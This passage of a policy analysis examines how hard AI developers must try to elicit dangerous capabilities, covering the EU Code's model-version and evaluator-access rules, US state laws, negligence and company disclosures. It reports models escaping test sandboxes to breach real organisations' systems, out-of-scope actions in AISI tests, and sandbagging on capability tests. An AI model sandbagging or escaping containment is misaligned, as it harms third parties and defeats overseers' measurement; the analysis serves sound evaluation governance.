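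Several conditions make a minimum period useful here. Central banks had run similar tests under a European framework since 2018, so the drafters had experience of how long such attacks take. A public authority follows each test, and the largest banks must use external testers, whose employer doesn't profit from a clean result. The test has no pass mark and produces a list of weaknesses to repair, so a flaw the testers miss doesn't become official evidence that the bank is safe.

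AI testing lacks most of this. Developers mainly test their own models and use low scores to justify releasing them. The techniques change within months, and extra effort can affect one test a lot and another almost not at all, so experience gives little support for any single number. Some of DORA's 12 weeks are needed for stealth, which doesn't matter when someone tests a model on a practice server with the owner's permission. A rule that copied DORA's period without its supervision would guarantee the length of the test but little about how hard the testers tried.

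The demonstration and the leg-up could transfer more easily, because neither depends on knowing the right number of hours. A rule could bar testers from recording a failure until the model has seen a worked example and been allowed to use every tool in the test. If the model failed to get a password in a task with several stages, the tester would give it the password and let it continue. The tester would report the assisted result separately, as under the packaging rule, so that nobody mistook it for the model's unaided work. A model that needs only one password to complete the rest of a network attack is much more worrying than one that fails at every stage, but without help both would score zero.

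## Which version must be tested, and with what access

However hard a tester works, the result depends on which version of the model they test, and a developer usually has several. Training leaves behind checkpoints, which are copies saved at successive stages. Researchers may keep a helpful-only version for their own work. Customers reach the released version through filters, separate programs that block dangerous requests and answers. Here are invented results for one model on the practice server:

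| Version | Success rate | Main reason for the score |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint from two months before release | 15% | Training was unfinished |
| Finished helpful-only version with a command line | 40% | It never refuses, but its tools are basic |
| Finished helpful-only version with a good scaffold | 60% | It can keep notes and retry |
| Released version with the filters off | 8% | It refuses most of the tasks |
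| Released version behind its filters | 0% | The filters stop the remaining attempts |

The company could truthfully report any of these figures as the model's score. The 0% describes what an ordinary customer can get, while the 60% is closer to what a group that stole the weights could get. If a rule requires only a test of "the model", the company can choose which one to report.

### How the Code defines "model"

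The glossary by Samwald and colleagues removes much of that choice. It recognises that one model can have many versions, with different fine-tuning, tools or safeguards. When a signatory assesses risk, "model" generally means all the versions that together create the systemic risk, including those that:

- are the most advanced
- correspond to the most advanced versions but have limited or no safety or security mitigations
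- are in wide use.

The company in the example must therefore consider the risk from the helpful-only version, even if it never sells that version. The company can probably ignore the old checkpoint, which is neither advanced nor widely used.

A signatory would have a weak argument that covering one of the three groups is enough. The groups are joined by "and/or", but the definition refers to "all model versions" that contribute to the risk, and the list after "including" is a minimum. The signatory need not run every test on every version, however. It can measure capability on the helpful-only version and test the safeguards on the released one. The Model Report must list the versions on the market or in use, with their differences in mitigations and risks, and describe how scores compare across versions, so a company that had measured 60% on one version and 0% on another could not report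 only the lower figure.

When the Code compares one model with another, however, "model" means a single version, and the glossary doesn't specify which one. The choice matters for Commitment 6, which exempts a model from the security duties if it is less capable than some model whose weights anyone can download. If the company used its 8% version in the comparison, the model might qualify only because it refused, and a thief could remove the refusals and have a much stronger model. The company should compare the version that shows the most capability, because the exemption depends on "capabilities" and a refusal isn't a lack of capability.

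### Access to the model's internals

Under Appendix 3.4, evaluation teams must have adequate access to the model. This includes the version with the fewest safety mitigations and, as appropriate, several kinds of technical detail:

- *Activations* are the internal signals that activation steering alters.
- *Gradients* show how a small change to each weight would change the output. Fine-tuning depends on them.
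- *Logits* are the raw scores the model gives to each possible next token. If a question has a one-token answer, the tester can see at once that the model gives the right one a 2% chance, instead of estimating this from hundreds of samples.
- *Chains of thought* are the reasoning that the model writes out before it answers. They may show that it recognised the test or gave up with most of its budget left.

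The words "as appropriate" give the signatory some discretion, but less than they would in everyday English, because the glossary ties them to what is necessary to deal with the risk. A team that suspects sandbagging can therefore argue that it needs activations, and the signatory can reply that the team could answer the same question by fine-tuning. The sentence is also ambiguous, so "as appropriate" might qualify the requirement to give access to the low-mitigation version too. Even then, a team measuring hacking ability would nearly always need that version.

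Teams must also receive information appropriate to the risk and the method, such as the system prompt (the model's standing instructions), relevant training data, test sets and past results. Testers can use the training data to check whether the model has already seen the answers.

Independent external evaluators get the same kinds of access before release, although the signatory may have to run background checks on anyone who could obtain unreleased weights. After release, under Measure 3.5, the signatory gives an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, its chains of thought, and the corresponding version with the fewest mitigations. The measure doesn't mention activations, gradients or logits. An outside evaluator could therefore discover an ability that refusals hid, but might not be able to examine the model's internals for signs of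 sandbagging.

The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* only committed signatories to "working towards" giving more evaluators grey- and white-box access, meaning a partial or full view of the model's internals. The final Code requires "adequate" access but does not define the term, so an evaluator and a company could disagree about whether it includes permission to fine-tune.

### When no helpful-only version exists

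Appendix 3.4 refers to a helpful-only version "if it exists", so it does not require a company to make one. A company that has not made one might offer evaluators only the released model.

This would rarely be enough. Some version always has the fewest mitigations, and the company can at least switch off the filters. It may also have a checkpoint from before it trained the model to refuse, but that checkpoint may follow instructions less well and so score too low for a different reason.

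The misuse floor still applies, so the company must match any relevant attacker who could train the model to stop refusing. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, estimated that a finished model could easily be modified for a few hundred dollars. That figure is old and general, but a company that has spent millions on training would struggle to argue that the work is too expensive.

Filtering the training data, which the Code counts as a safety mitigation, is harder to undo. If a company removed dangerous virology papers before training, no version of the model has learned from them, and producing one would mean repeating the training. A tester can approximate such a version by fine-tuning the finished model on the missing papers. Whether the company must do this depends on the attacker's access. A group that can download the weights can collect the papers and try the same fine-tuning, but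 a customer with a chat account can only paste them into a prompt.

A company may reasonably choose not to keep a helpful-only version because someone might steal it. But a thief who takes the released model's weights can remove the refusals cheaply, so not keeping one gives limited protection against theft. It gives more protection against employees and contractors, who could misuse a helpful-only version through their normal access.

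### When a stronger checkpoint appears after testing

Training may continue during the weeks an evaluation takes. Suppose testers receive a checkpoint in March that breaks into 30% of the practice servers, and the company plans to release a later checkpoint in April that would break into 45%. The March result would then understate what the released model can do.

The Code requires a full assessment before the model goes on the market, but the company needn't repeat parts of an earlier assessment that are "still appropriate". To check whether the March results still apply, the company could run a sample of the hacking tasks on both the checkpoint tested then and the one it plans to release, with the same scaffold and a large budget. If the scores matched, the company would have some basis for keeping the March results. A gap of 15 points would be a clear reason to repeat the whole test.

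Under Measure 7.6, changes after release, such as further post-training, new tools or more computing power when the model runs, may require an updated Model Report. If a deliberate change requires an update, the company must complete the update and a new full assessment before putting the changed model on the market.

The rule is looser for a checkpoint that stays inside the company. If it counts as a version of the existing model, the company must complete the update within a "reasonable amount of time" after learning of the change. If it counts as a new model, the company doesn't have to provide a Model Report until it places that model on the market. The glossary treats versions "fine-tuned for different purposes" as one model, but doesn't specify how much further training produces a new one. A company could therefore postpone the full assessment by calling the checkpoint a new model,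 although it would still have to run the lighter tests during development.

The second draft was stricter here. It required risk assessment before both internal and external deployment and at milestones during training, and suggested an assessment after every two- to fourfold increase in effective compute. In the final Code, signatories choose and justify their own trigger points for the lighter tests.

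The safety margin has to cover some of the remaining gap. The Model Report must also outline how the signatory intends to develop the model over the next six months, so an official can compare the margin with those plans. A margin of five points would be hard to defend if the signatory planned another large round of training and the previous round had added 15 points.

### Two older American formulas

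American drafters had already tried to define dangerous models by what the models could do without safeguards. President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (October 2023) created a category called "dual-use foundation model". It covered large general models that performed very well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, or "could be easily modified" to do so. A model met the definition even if its developer gave it to users with technical safeguards meant to block the dangerous uses. CNAS explained this clause by noting that anyone able to modify a model could easily train away its refusals.

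Under that definition, the 0% score in the example would have been irrelevant. But the clause determined which models the order covered, not how developers had to test them. The order defined red-teaming as finding flaws in "an AI system", which could mean either a bare model or a finished product with its filters. It also gave no measure of "easily". Removing refusals for a few hundred dollars clearly qualifies, but an attack with the seven-figure budget that OpenAI assumed for gpt-oss probably does not.

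A Californian bill, SB 1047, went further. Its first version, the State of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), defined "hazardous capability" to include one that would appear only after outside experts had fine-tuned or otherwise modified the model to demonstrate it. Modification included further training, new tools or data, integration with other software, and the removal of safeguards.

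The bill connected this definition to testing. If a developer could not rule out a hazardous capability before training, it needed a written protocol identifying tests that could do so with a reasonable margin for safety. The protocol had to explain in detail how the tests accounted for expert modifications and include enough detail for others to replicate the tests. Testing only the released version with simple prompts would not have met these requirements.

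The definition set no limit on the experts' resources, so with enough new data and computing power they could turn almost any large model into a dangerous one. The bill excluded some extreme cases, because a capability counted only if the harm would be significantly harder to cause without access to a model covered by the bill. For example, experts who trained a complete weapon recipe into a model would already have the recipe, so the model might add little. But this condition did not exclude an enormous training run that gave the model a new skill.

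According to a California Assembly committee analysis, a later version would, from 2027, count a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a covered model itself if the fine-tuning used more computing power than a set threshold. One could then treat smaller modifications as part of the original developer's test, and larger ones as new models with their own assessments.

Neither text is in force. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records that another order rescinded the 2023 order on 20 January 2025, and California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. The Code sets a better limit than either because it requires the tester to match a particular attacker. But SB 1047's requirement to explain how the tests allow for expert modification was clearer than the Code's "if it exists". A drafter could add that requirement to the Code without adopting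 the unlimited expert.

### When the test itself is dangerous

A version without safeguards can do harm during the test. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a review of 141,006 evaluation runs had found three incidents in which its models reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. In a statement quoted in Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026), the company blamed a misconfiguration that neither it nor its evaluation partner, Irregular, had noticed. Days earlier, OpenAI had announced that some of its models had escaped an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

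IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Suspends Cyber Evaluations After Finding Claude Accessed Real Company Systems* reports that Anthropic had tested the models without their public guardrails to measure their underlying ability. Appendix 3.4 calls for much the same access. Anthropic also said that the guardrails would have blocked the behaviour. If the company's judgement is right, the safeguards that interfere with measurement would also have protected the three organisations.

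Anthropic halted its external cyber evaluations and later resumed them under new practices, according to *Anthropic остановила кибериспытания Claude после несанкционированных действий моделей* (2026), a Russian press report on the company's 31 August statement.

Britain's AISI had a similar problem in tests with cyber filters off and intentional internet access. Diario TI's *Anthropic frena las evaluaciones externas de IA tras incidentes de ciberseguridad* reports that AISI found 19 actions outside the authorised scope in 10 of 122 runs, and no evidence of resulting harm. This rate can't be compared with Anthropic's, which is far lower, because AISI counted any action outside the authorised scope and Anthropic counted actual break-ins.

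For heightened access, the Code requires signatories to take account of "the potential risks to model security" and adopt appropriate measures. Those words fit the theft or leak of a model better than an attack by the model on someone else's server. The second draft covered both more explicitly, since signatories were to use more security with riskier elicitation methods to prevent the spread of dangerous models and "harmful actions by the elicited model".

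That draft identified the right danger but was vague about how to address it. It referred signatories to a measure made up mostly of security reviews, red-teaming and intrusion detection, which are better at keeping out attackers than at containing a model. The final Code calls for sandboxes (isolated environments for running a model), but only to reduce the risk that the model copies its own weights elsewhere. When an outside evaluator uses a model over the internet, the weights stay with the developer. The evaluator's own test machines also need isolation, but the Code does not clearly require it. The Code requires evaluators to have appropriate information security protocols, but these need not include a check that the test network is closed.

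If a model's involvement leads to a serious cybersecurity breach, the signatory must send the AI Office an initial report within five days of learning of that involvement. This duty covers the model's whole life, including evaluation before release. A serious incident or near miss can also require an updated Model Report.

Appendix 3.5 requires independent external evaluation before release unless the model is similarly safe to an earlier one or the signatory can't find a qualified evaluator. It has no exception for a company that pauses external tests because they have become unsafe, so the company would have to delay the release until testing resumed. That is the right result, because otherwise the company could release a model whose dangerous abilities no outsider has measured.

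Anthropic has asked outside evaluators who test pre-release models with reduced safeguards to work by default in isolated environments without internet access. It also wants them to check the configuration before each test, state which actions are allowed, and monitor the model live. A future version of the Code could require all of this without reducing evaluators' access to the model.

Some of these controls can lower the score. The use floor still applies, and many customers' agents browse the web. Testers can put copies of useful websites inside the sandbox, but the copies won't include everything the model might look for. Anthropic's monitoring software also ends a task when it detects an attempt to leave the test environment. If a model succeeds in 20 of 100 runs and the monitor stops another 10, the success rate is 20% with the stopped runs counted as failures, 22% with them left out,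 and 30% with them counted as successes. The tester should report the stopped runs separately and use the 30% when deciding whether the model could be over a danger threshold.

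## Reasonable care and self-written promises in United States statutes

The three American state laws, in California, New York and Illinois, require large developers to publish their own safety rules and follow them. None of the laws specifies which version of a model a developer must test or how hard the testers must try. Whether a company has to fine-tune a model before testing it therefore depends mostly on what the company has promised.

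### How California makes a promise binding

SB 53's main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) requires each of them to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework describing how it "approaches" ten subjects.

One of the ten is setting and assessing thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is, broadly, a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The act doesn't prescribe how to find out whether a model has reached a threshold.

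For cyberattacks, the definition covers only a model that acts without meaningful human oversight. A company could therefore write a hacking threshold that covers only autonomous attacks, leaving out criminals who use the model as an assistant. Under the EU Code, a signatory whose risk scenario included such a criminal would have to match that criminal's ability to draw out the model's capabilities.

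The word "elicit" appears only in the act's definitions of a critical safety incident. Such an incident includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The definition excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it. A developer that catches its model deliberately failing a hacking test may have to report this to the state within 15 days, because the test was designed to elicit hacking, not deception. The developer could argue that a capability test is neither a control nor monitoring.

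The duty to comply with the framework is what gives an elicitation promise legal force. Suppose a company skips fine-tuning before it tests a model on the practice server. The result depends on which of these invented promises it has published:

| Promise in the framework | Has the company broken it? | What the state would have to prove |
|---|---|---|
| To fine-tune a helpful-only version on hacking tasks before every release | Yes | That the training run did not take place |
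| To match the methods of a criminal group with $1 million | Probably | That such a group would have fine-tuned the model, and that the company's other methods brought out less |
| To use appropriate elicitation methods | Probably not | That nobody could reasonably call the test appropriate |

Only the Attorney General can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. For a company just above the revenue threshold, that maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue. Late amendments cut the maximum from $10 million, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. The act does not specify whether a company that skips fine-tuning in ten evaluations has committed one violation or ten.

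Failing to publish a "compliant document" is itself a violation. But a company arguably describes how it approaches the subject by stating that it uses the methods it considers appropriate. The framework must also cover how the company approaches "industry-consensus best practices", which the company could do by writing that it reviews them every year.

The final act dropped two requirements that would have given companies less discretion. The digests in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) show that an earlier version of the bill would have required a protocol describing the company's testing procedures "in specific detail" and, from 2030, a yearly outside audit.

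### A test of reasonableness in the rule on false statements

SB 53 also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers also must not make such statements about their compliance with their own frameworks. The prohibition doesn't cover statements made in good faith that were "reasonable under the circumstances". Legislators added this exception in the same late amendments that cut the penalty.

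SB 53 comes closest to an effort standard where it requires a company that believed its own false statement to show that the statement was also reasonable. Suppose a company's test software cuts off half the instructions, the model scores zero, and the company publishes a statement that the model can't break into a protected server. The company believes this false statement, but the Attorney General could argue that it was unreasonable because nobody had read the transcripts.

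The company can reduce its exposure by claiming less. If it reports only that the model scored zero in its tests, the statement is true but might still mislead if the company knew about the fault. A large developer must still publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results when it releases a new model, but the act doesn't require those summaries to describe the elicitation.

Enforcement also depends on someone learning that a test fell short. SB 53 prohibits retaliation against employees responsible for assessing critical safety risks who report violations to the Attorney General. An engineer in that role who knows that the company skipped a promised fine-tuning run can therefore report it with legal protection. They have much less to report if the framework promised only to use appropriate methods, unless the company made a false statement or the danger is specific and substantial.

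### What New York removed

New York's legislature passed a more demanding testing clause in June 2025. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) required a large developer to write and implement a safety protocol that would "describe in detail the testing procedure". The procedure had to evaluate whether the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also had to cover whether someone could raise that risk in any of several ways, including:

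- modifying the model
- running it with more computing power
- combining it with other software
- using it to create another frontier model.

The clause never used the word "elicitation", but it covered most elicitation techniques. Fine-tuning and refusal removal modify a model, longer reasoning and repeated attempts use more computing power, and scaffolding is other software used with the model. A company that had tested only its released product, with one bare prompt per question, could not have described a procedure that addressed these possibilities.

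The clause did not specify how much modification or computing power the tester had to consider. Its standard of "unreasonable risk" would probably have set the limit, so a developer could have left out an attacker who spends a billion dollars on further training, but not one who spends a few hundred dollars to remove the model's refusals.

The developer also had to record its tests and results in enough detail for outsiders to replicate them, and keep the records for as long as the model was deployed and for five years afterward. An even earlier draft on the New York State Senate's website would have required compliance terms specific enough for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed its protocol. Legislators removed that requirement before the bill passed.

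Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes to it, and signed those changes on 27 March 2026. The version in force from January 2027, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaces the original article with a near-copy of California's act.

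| Provision | Passed in June 2025 | In force from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Modification, extra computing power, other software | The testing procedure had to cover them | The framework need not mention them |
| Test records | Detailed enough for outsiders to replicate the tests | No such requirement |
| Release of a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Prohibited | No such prohibition |
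| Maximum penalty, first and later violations | $10 million and $30 million | $1 million and $3 million |
| Court orders | The Attorney General could seek an injunction | The act mentions only civil penalties |

New York's new act is stricter than California's in one respect, because it requires the framework to describe "in detail how" the company "handles" the ten subjects, which include assessing capability thresholds. A single sentence about appropriate methods would be harder to defend in New York. A company that publishes one framework for the whole country may therefore have to meet New York's standard, and California could then hold the company to the same promises.

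New York could also recover some of what it lost without passing another law. The act sets up an office in the Department of Financial Services that can make rules to implement the act and may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements". The office could ask each developer to publish the token budget, number of attempts, scaffold and model version behind each dangerous-capability result. It probably couldn't require a particular budget, because its power is limited to implementing the act and obtaining information, and the act sets no standard for the tests.

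### What an auditor has to examine

Starting in 2028, Illinois will require a yearly independent audit, which the final text from the Illinois General Assembly describes as an "audit of compliance with the requirements of this Section". Those requirements include following the developer's own framework. An earlier text of the bill, also from the General Assembly, covers the same ten subjects as California's act and uses the same verb, "approaches".

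In the audit report, the auditor must state whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. The auditor can also recommend better policies for ensuring compliance, but does not have to give an opinion on whether the testing was good enough to find a dangerous capability.

An auditor should report a deviation if a company promised 50 million tokens per task and used 2.5 million. But if the company promised only "an appropriate budget", the auditor may have nothing to report, however badly tests with 2.5 million tokens understate what the model can do.

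An auditor could still have to judge the adequacy of testing under the rule on false statements, which is in the same section and has the same exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. To confirm that a company had reasonable grounds for denying a capability, the auditor has to look at how the company tested for it. A cautious auditor might read the rule more narrowly and check only that the published numbers match the internal ones.

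The auditor is better equipped than its task requires. It gets all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company published, and it must have experience employing or hiring people with technical expertise in frontier-model safety. Such people could judge an elicitation effort if asked. The act refers the auditor to "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but METR's guidelines on elicitation are not yet widely enough accepted to qualify.

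The developer must publish the report within 30 days, with redactions. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) lists penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Publication may deter an open breach more than the fines do, but it will embarrass a company only if its promise was clear enough for readers to tell that the company broke it.

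California passed two laws on auditors in September 2026. AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. Its companion, SB 813, provides for the state to designate "independent verification organizations". The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) describes these as auditors with proven expertise in assessing a model's risks and choosing the metrics and methods for doing so.

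That expertise is close to what is needed to assess elicitation, and applicants must disclose the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. But SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that looks at the internal controls, processes or systems "necessary for compliance with state law". For a frontier developer, that law is mainly SB 53, so the audit again depends on the developer's own framework. Developers are not required to hire any of these organisations.

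Under a previous version of SB 813, a new commission would have written two separate sets of standards, according to the California Assembly's analysis. One would have set the minimum for compliance with the law, and the other, called "advanced safety standards", would have reflected emerging best practices. An auditor applying the advanced standards could have assessed the quality of a developer's fine-tuning. The final law still lets the designating agency draw on emerging best practices when it decides which auditors qualify, so the agency could require elicitation skills. It has until 1 January 2028 to write the requirements.

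### A skipped fine-tuning run in court

The final version of the vetoed SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to keep their models from posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Unlike all the rules above, this standard doesn't depend on what the developer has promised.

Reasonable care can still apply to developers despite the veto. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act both leave existing legal remedies in place, so a victim can still sue for negligence, where reasonable care is the usual standard. Both acts also contain a finding that collective safety will depend in part on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks. The finding carries no penalty, but a victim's lawyer could quote it in a negligence suit.

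Suppose a developer tests a model on practice servers with a good scaffold but no fine-tuning. The model succeeds 20% of the time, below the developer's danger threshold of 40%, and the developer releases it with light safeguards. Its main rivals routinely fine-tune their models before such tests. The developer also sells a service that lets customers fine-tune the model on their own data. Ten months later, a criminal group uses the service to train the model on hacking examples, and the improved model breaks into a hospital chain and causes $300 million in damage.

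The hospitals would first have to persuade the court that the developer owed a duty of care to strangers. The service helps their case. The developer was selling the technique it had left out of its test, so it could hardly claim that it didn't expect anyone to use that technique.

The court would then ask whether skipping the fine-tuning was unreasonable. Its use by rivals is good evidence that the step was practical and that people in the field thought it worthwhile. SB 1047's final text went further and listed a comparison with the protocols of developers of similarly powerful models among the factors a court should consider. In ordinary negligence law, industry custom isn't decisive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for not carrying working radios, although most of the industry didn't supply them. The hospitals could therefore still have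 won if the developer's rivals had skipped fine-tuning too.

Reasonable care also depends on cost. Courts sometimes use a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), which requires a precaution if it costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Suppose the fine-tuning and new tests would have cost $500,000 and would have prevented a $300 million loss. If the chance of that loss was 1 in 500, the expected loss was $600,000, and the formula required the developer to pay for them. If the chance was 1 in 1,000, the expected loss was only $300,000, and the developer could skip them. Nobody can estimate that probability to within a factor of two, so the two sides' experts could defend estimates that lead to opposite results.

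The hospitals would probably struggle most to prove causation. They would have to show that fine-tuning would have revealed the ability, and that the developer would then have added safeguards that stopped the attack. An expert could rerun the test on the old model if the developer still had a copy and enough records to rebuild the set-up. The June 2025 version of the RAISE Act would have required the developer to keep those records. Without them, the court would have to guess whether the score would have reached 40% or stopped at 30%.

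The developer would also blame the criminals. The June 2025 text counted harm caused by another person only if the developer's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, the other person's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable and probable consequence of the developer's conduct, and reasonable measures could have prevented the harm. A court deciding an ordinary negligence claim would probably apply a similar test.

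If the developer had hired an auditor, an audit that followed one of the state's standards would be relevant to the case under SB 813 "but not conclusive". An audit that confirmed only that the developer had kept to its framework shouldn't help the developer much, because the hospitals' complaint is that the framework required too little.

All of this happens after the attack. The court is supposed to judge the developer by what it could have known on the day of release, but the court already knows that the model could break into hospitals. SB 1047 would not have changed the timing much, because its final text reserved most of its penalties for violations that had caused harm or posed an imminent threat. Under the June 2025 version of the RAISE Act, New York's Attorney General could have asked a judge to stop the release. The judge could then have considered the question about fine-tuning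 in time to protect the hospitals, but only if the state had known about the missing test.

### What developers have promised

The argument for leaving elicitation to reasonable care and companies' own promises is that elicitation techniques change faster than statutes. A court in 2028 can ask what a careful tester would have done in 2027, including things nobody had thought of when the law passed. Companies' frameworks can also stay current, since all three states require developers to review them every year. And the developer knows its model best, so it can focus its effort where it makes a difference.

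Frameworks published before SB 53 took effect give mixed support to this argument. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 committed the company to at least basic fine-tuning to make the model follow instructions, use tools and refuse less. Beyond that, Anthropic promised only to consider what a realistic attacker might gain from better scaffolding, further fine-tuning and expert prompts. An official could check whether the company had done the basic fine-tuning, but would find it hard to prove that it hadn't considered the rest. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025 was looser. The company wrote that it would "seek" to equip its models with "appropriate" scaffolding and other augmentations, and both words would leave room for a weak test.

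The December 2023 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* committed the company to testing models that it had fine-tuned for the particular kind of misuse, without safeguards. The April 2025 version promised tests on a model that rarely refused, with the highest-capability settings and the best scaffolds then available, but it mentioned fine-tuning only as an example of what to do if the company planned to release the weights. If SB 53 had applied throughout, testing a closed model without fine-tuning would have broken the earlier promise but not the later one.

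Although the 2025 wording was weaker in some ways, its promise to use the best available scaffolds was demanding, and OpenAI might have had trouble keeping it. In the gpt-oss tests that summer, OpenAI used scaffolds more basic than some already published, and under a law like SB 53, an Attorney General could have asked why.

That question illustrates the main objection to this approach, which is that the company with the strictest framework has the most ways to break it. OpenAI would have risked a fine because it had promised the best, while a company that promised something appropriate could have used the same basic scaffolds without that risk. Lawyers for the stricter company can therefore advise it to test just as hard but promise less. The public then loses a commitment, and the company can test less when it is under pressure to meet a release date, without breaking any law.

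Negligence law partly offsets this, because a company that promised little can still be held liable. But a claim depends on someone suffering harm, finding out which model was involved and proving what a better test would have shown. Negligence law also deters less as the harm gets larger. A company with $500 million in revenue may not be able to pay for $1 billion in damage. Other people would bear the rest, so the company has less reason to count that part of the loss when deciding whether a fine-tuning run is worth the cost.

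Developers can also easily rewrite their promises. In all three states, a developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification, which doesn't have to be a good one. A company could drop its fine-tuning promise on 1 March, release an untuned model on 5 March and publish the change on 31 March. The Attorney General could argue that the company still had to comply with the framework on its website, but the acts don't state which version applies until the company publishes the change.

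A legislature could close that gap by making a weaker promise take effect only after it is published, and only for models whose testing has not begun. The clause New York dropped would remove most of the vagueness. It would require a developer to describe how it tests for modification, extra computing power and other software, without tying it to a technique that may be out of date in a year.

A statute can also borrow a standard from another jurisdiction. A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly would treat a developer with a suitable protocol as complying with one of its duties if the developer agreed to the safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU AI Act, which covers codes of practice. A developer that relied on the present Code to meet this duty would therefore be agreeing to Appendix 3.2, which calls for "at least state-of-the-art" elicitation.

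## What developers disclose about their elicitation

A company that has signed the Code must describe its elicitation to the AI Office, but it has to tell the public much less. Outsiders rely mainly on system cards, the reports that developers publish when they release a model. Two published comparisons examine what companies report or promise about elicitation, and a company that does well in one may do badly in the other.

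### Eight companies compared with Appendix 3.2

In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, compared eight companies' documents with Appendix 3.2. For one model from each company, it noted which elicitation techniques the company had reported in each area of risk.

| Company and model | Techniques reported |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Hacking: flexible token limits, a code editor, a command line, and scaffolding that summarises long sessions. Weapons: longer reasoning, five attempts on a virology test, prompts revised after failures, tools, helpful-only versions |
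| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Hacking: 12 attempts, tools. AI self-improvement: several attempts. Unspecified tests: helpful-only versions, scaffolding, prompting |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Hacking: scaffolding, tools, prompting, 10 to 50 attempts. Weapons: prompting. Deception: scaffolding, 50 retries. AI research: scaffolding, limits on time and runs |
| Meta (Llama 4), xAI (Grok-4), DeepSeek (R1), Z.ai (GLM-4.6), Alibaba (Qwen3-Max) | None mentioned |

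OpenAI reported using helpful-only versions "where relevant" but didn't specify which evaluations used them, so a reader can't tell whether refusals lowered a particular score. None of the entries clearly reports fine-tuning on dangerous tasks, although Appendix 3.2 lists fine-tuning among its examples. OpenAI's "custom post-training" might include it, but the only example OpenAI gives is the helpful-only version.

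The Future of Life Institute lists 43 runs of 45 minutes and 16 runs of two hours for Google DeepMind's tests of AI research. Each set totals about 32 hours, so the total alone would not show how the time was divided. That detail is useful because McFadyen and colleagues found that dividing the same budget into shorter runs can help on one test and hurt on another.

The five blank entries show only that the companies did not disclose this information. Any of them may have tested its model thoroughly in private, and Meta had refused to sign the Code. xAI's silence is harder to excuse because, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* points out, it released Grok 4 without a model card after committing in its framework to share evaluation results.

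### Promises compared with disclosure

In that study, researchers at the non-profit SaferAI scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria. One criterion is whether a framework justifies its elicitation as comprehensive enough to match potential threat actors. To score well, a company has to explain why its methods would give an upper limit on what those actors could get out of the model, and provide details such as how much compute it uses for fine-tuning.

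| Score on matching threat actors | Companies |
|---|---|
| 90% | OpenAI |
| 75% | Anthropic, Microsoft |
| 50% | G42, Google DeepMind, Meta |
| 25% | Amazon |
| 0% | Cohere, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA, xAI |

The criterion accounts for 30% of the marks for monitoring capabilities and 1.5% of the overall score, so readers can infer very little about elicitation from a framework's overall rating.

Even OpenAI's 90% reflects only what its framework promises, because the researchers checked whether frameworks described the required processes, not whether those processes worked. Most tests also can't establish an upper limit on a model's capabilities. No company scored above 50% on a related criterion, how it allows for later improvements such as new scaffolding, or above 25% on having outsiders vet its test methods. All twelve companies scored zero on promising to let outside evaluators write their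 reports without interference.

Five companies appear in both comparisons. Meta and Google DeepMind each scored 50% for their promises, but Google DeepMind reported numbers of attempts for its model, while Meta reported no techniques. OpenAI made the strongest promise but did not report which tests each technique applied to. Anthropic's and xAI's reporting matched their promises more closely. Anthropic scored 75% for its promise and reported one of the fullest lists of techniques, while xAI had neither a promise nor any reported techniques.

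Both comparisons are now dated. The SaferAI study assessed Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. SaferAI also disclosed in the study that it had helped write G42's framework. Two system cards from September 2026 give more recent information.

### Biology tests for Claude Mythos 5.1

Anthropic's *System Card* (1 September 2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which have identical weights but different safeguards. Anthropic uses two danger thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a known kind of weapon, and CB-2 if it could replace the scarce experts needed to develop a new kind. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having CB-1 abilities and concludes, "with some uncertainty", that it falls short of CB-2.

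Under-elicitation matters much more when a company concludes that its model falls short of CB-2 than when it has already assumed the model is dangerous and added safeguards. In the second case, a higher score changes little. But the reliability of the CB-2 conclusion depends on how hard evaluators tried to disprove it.

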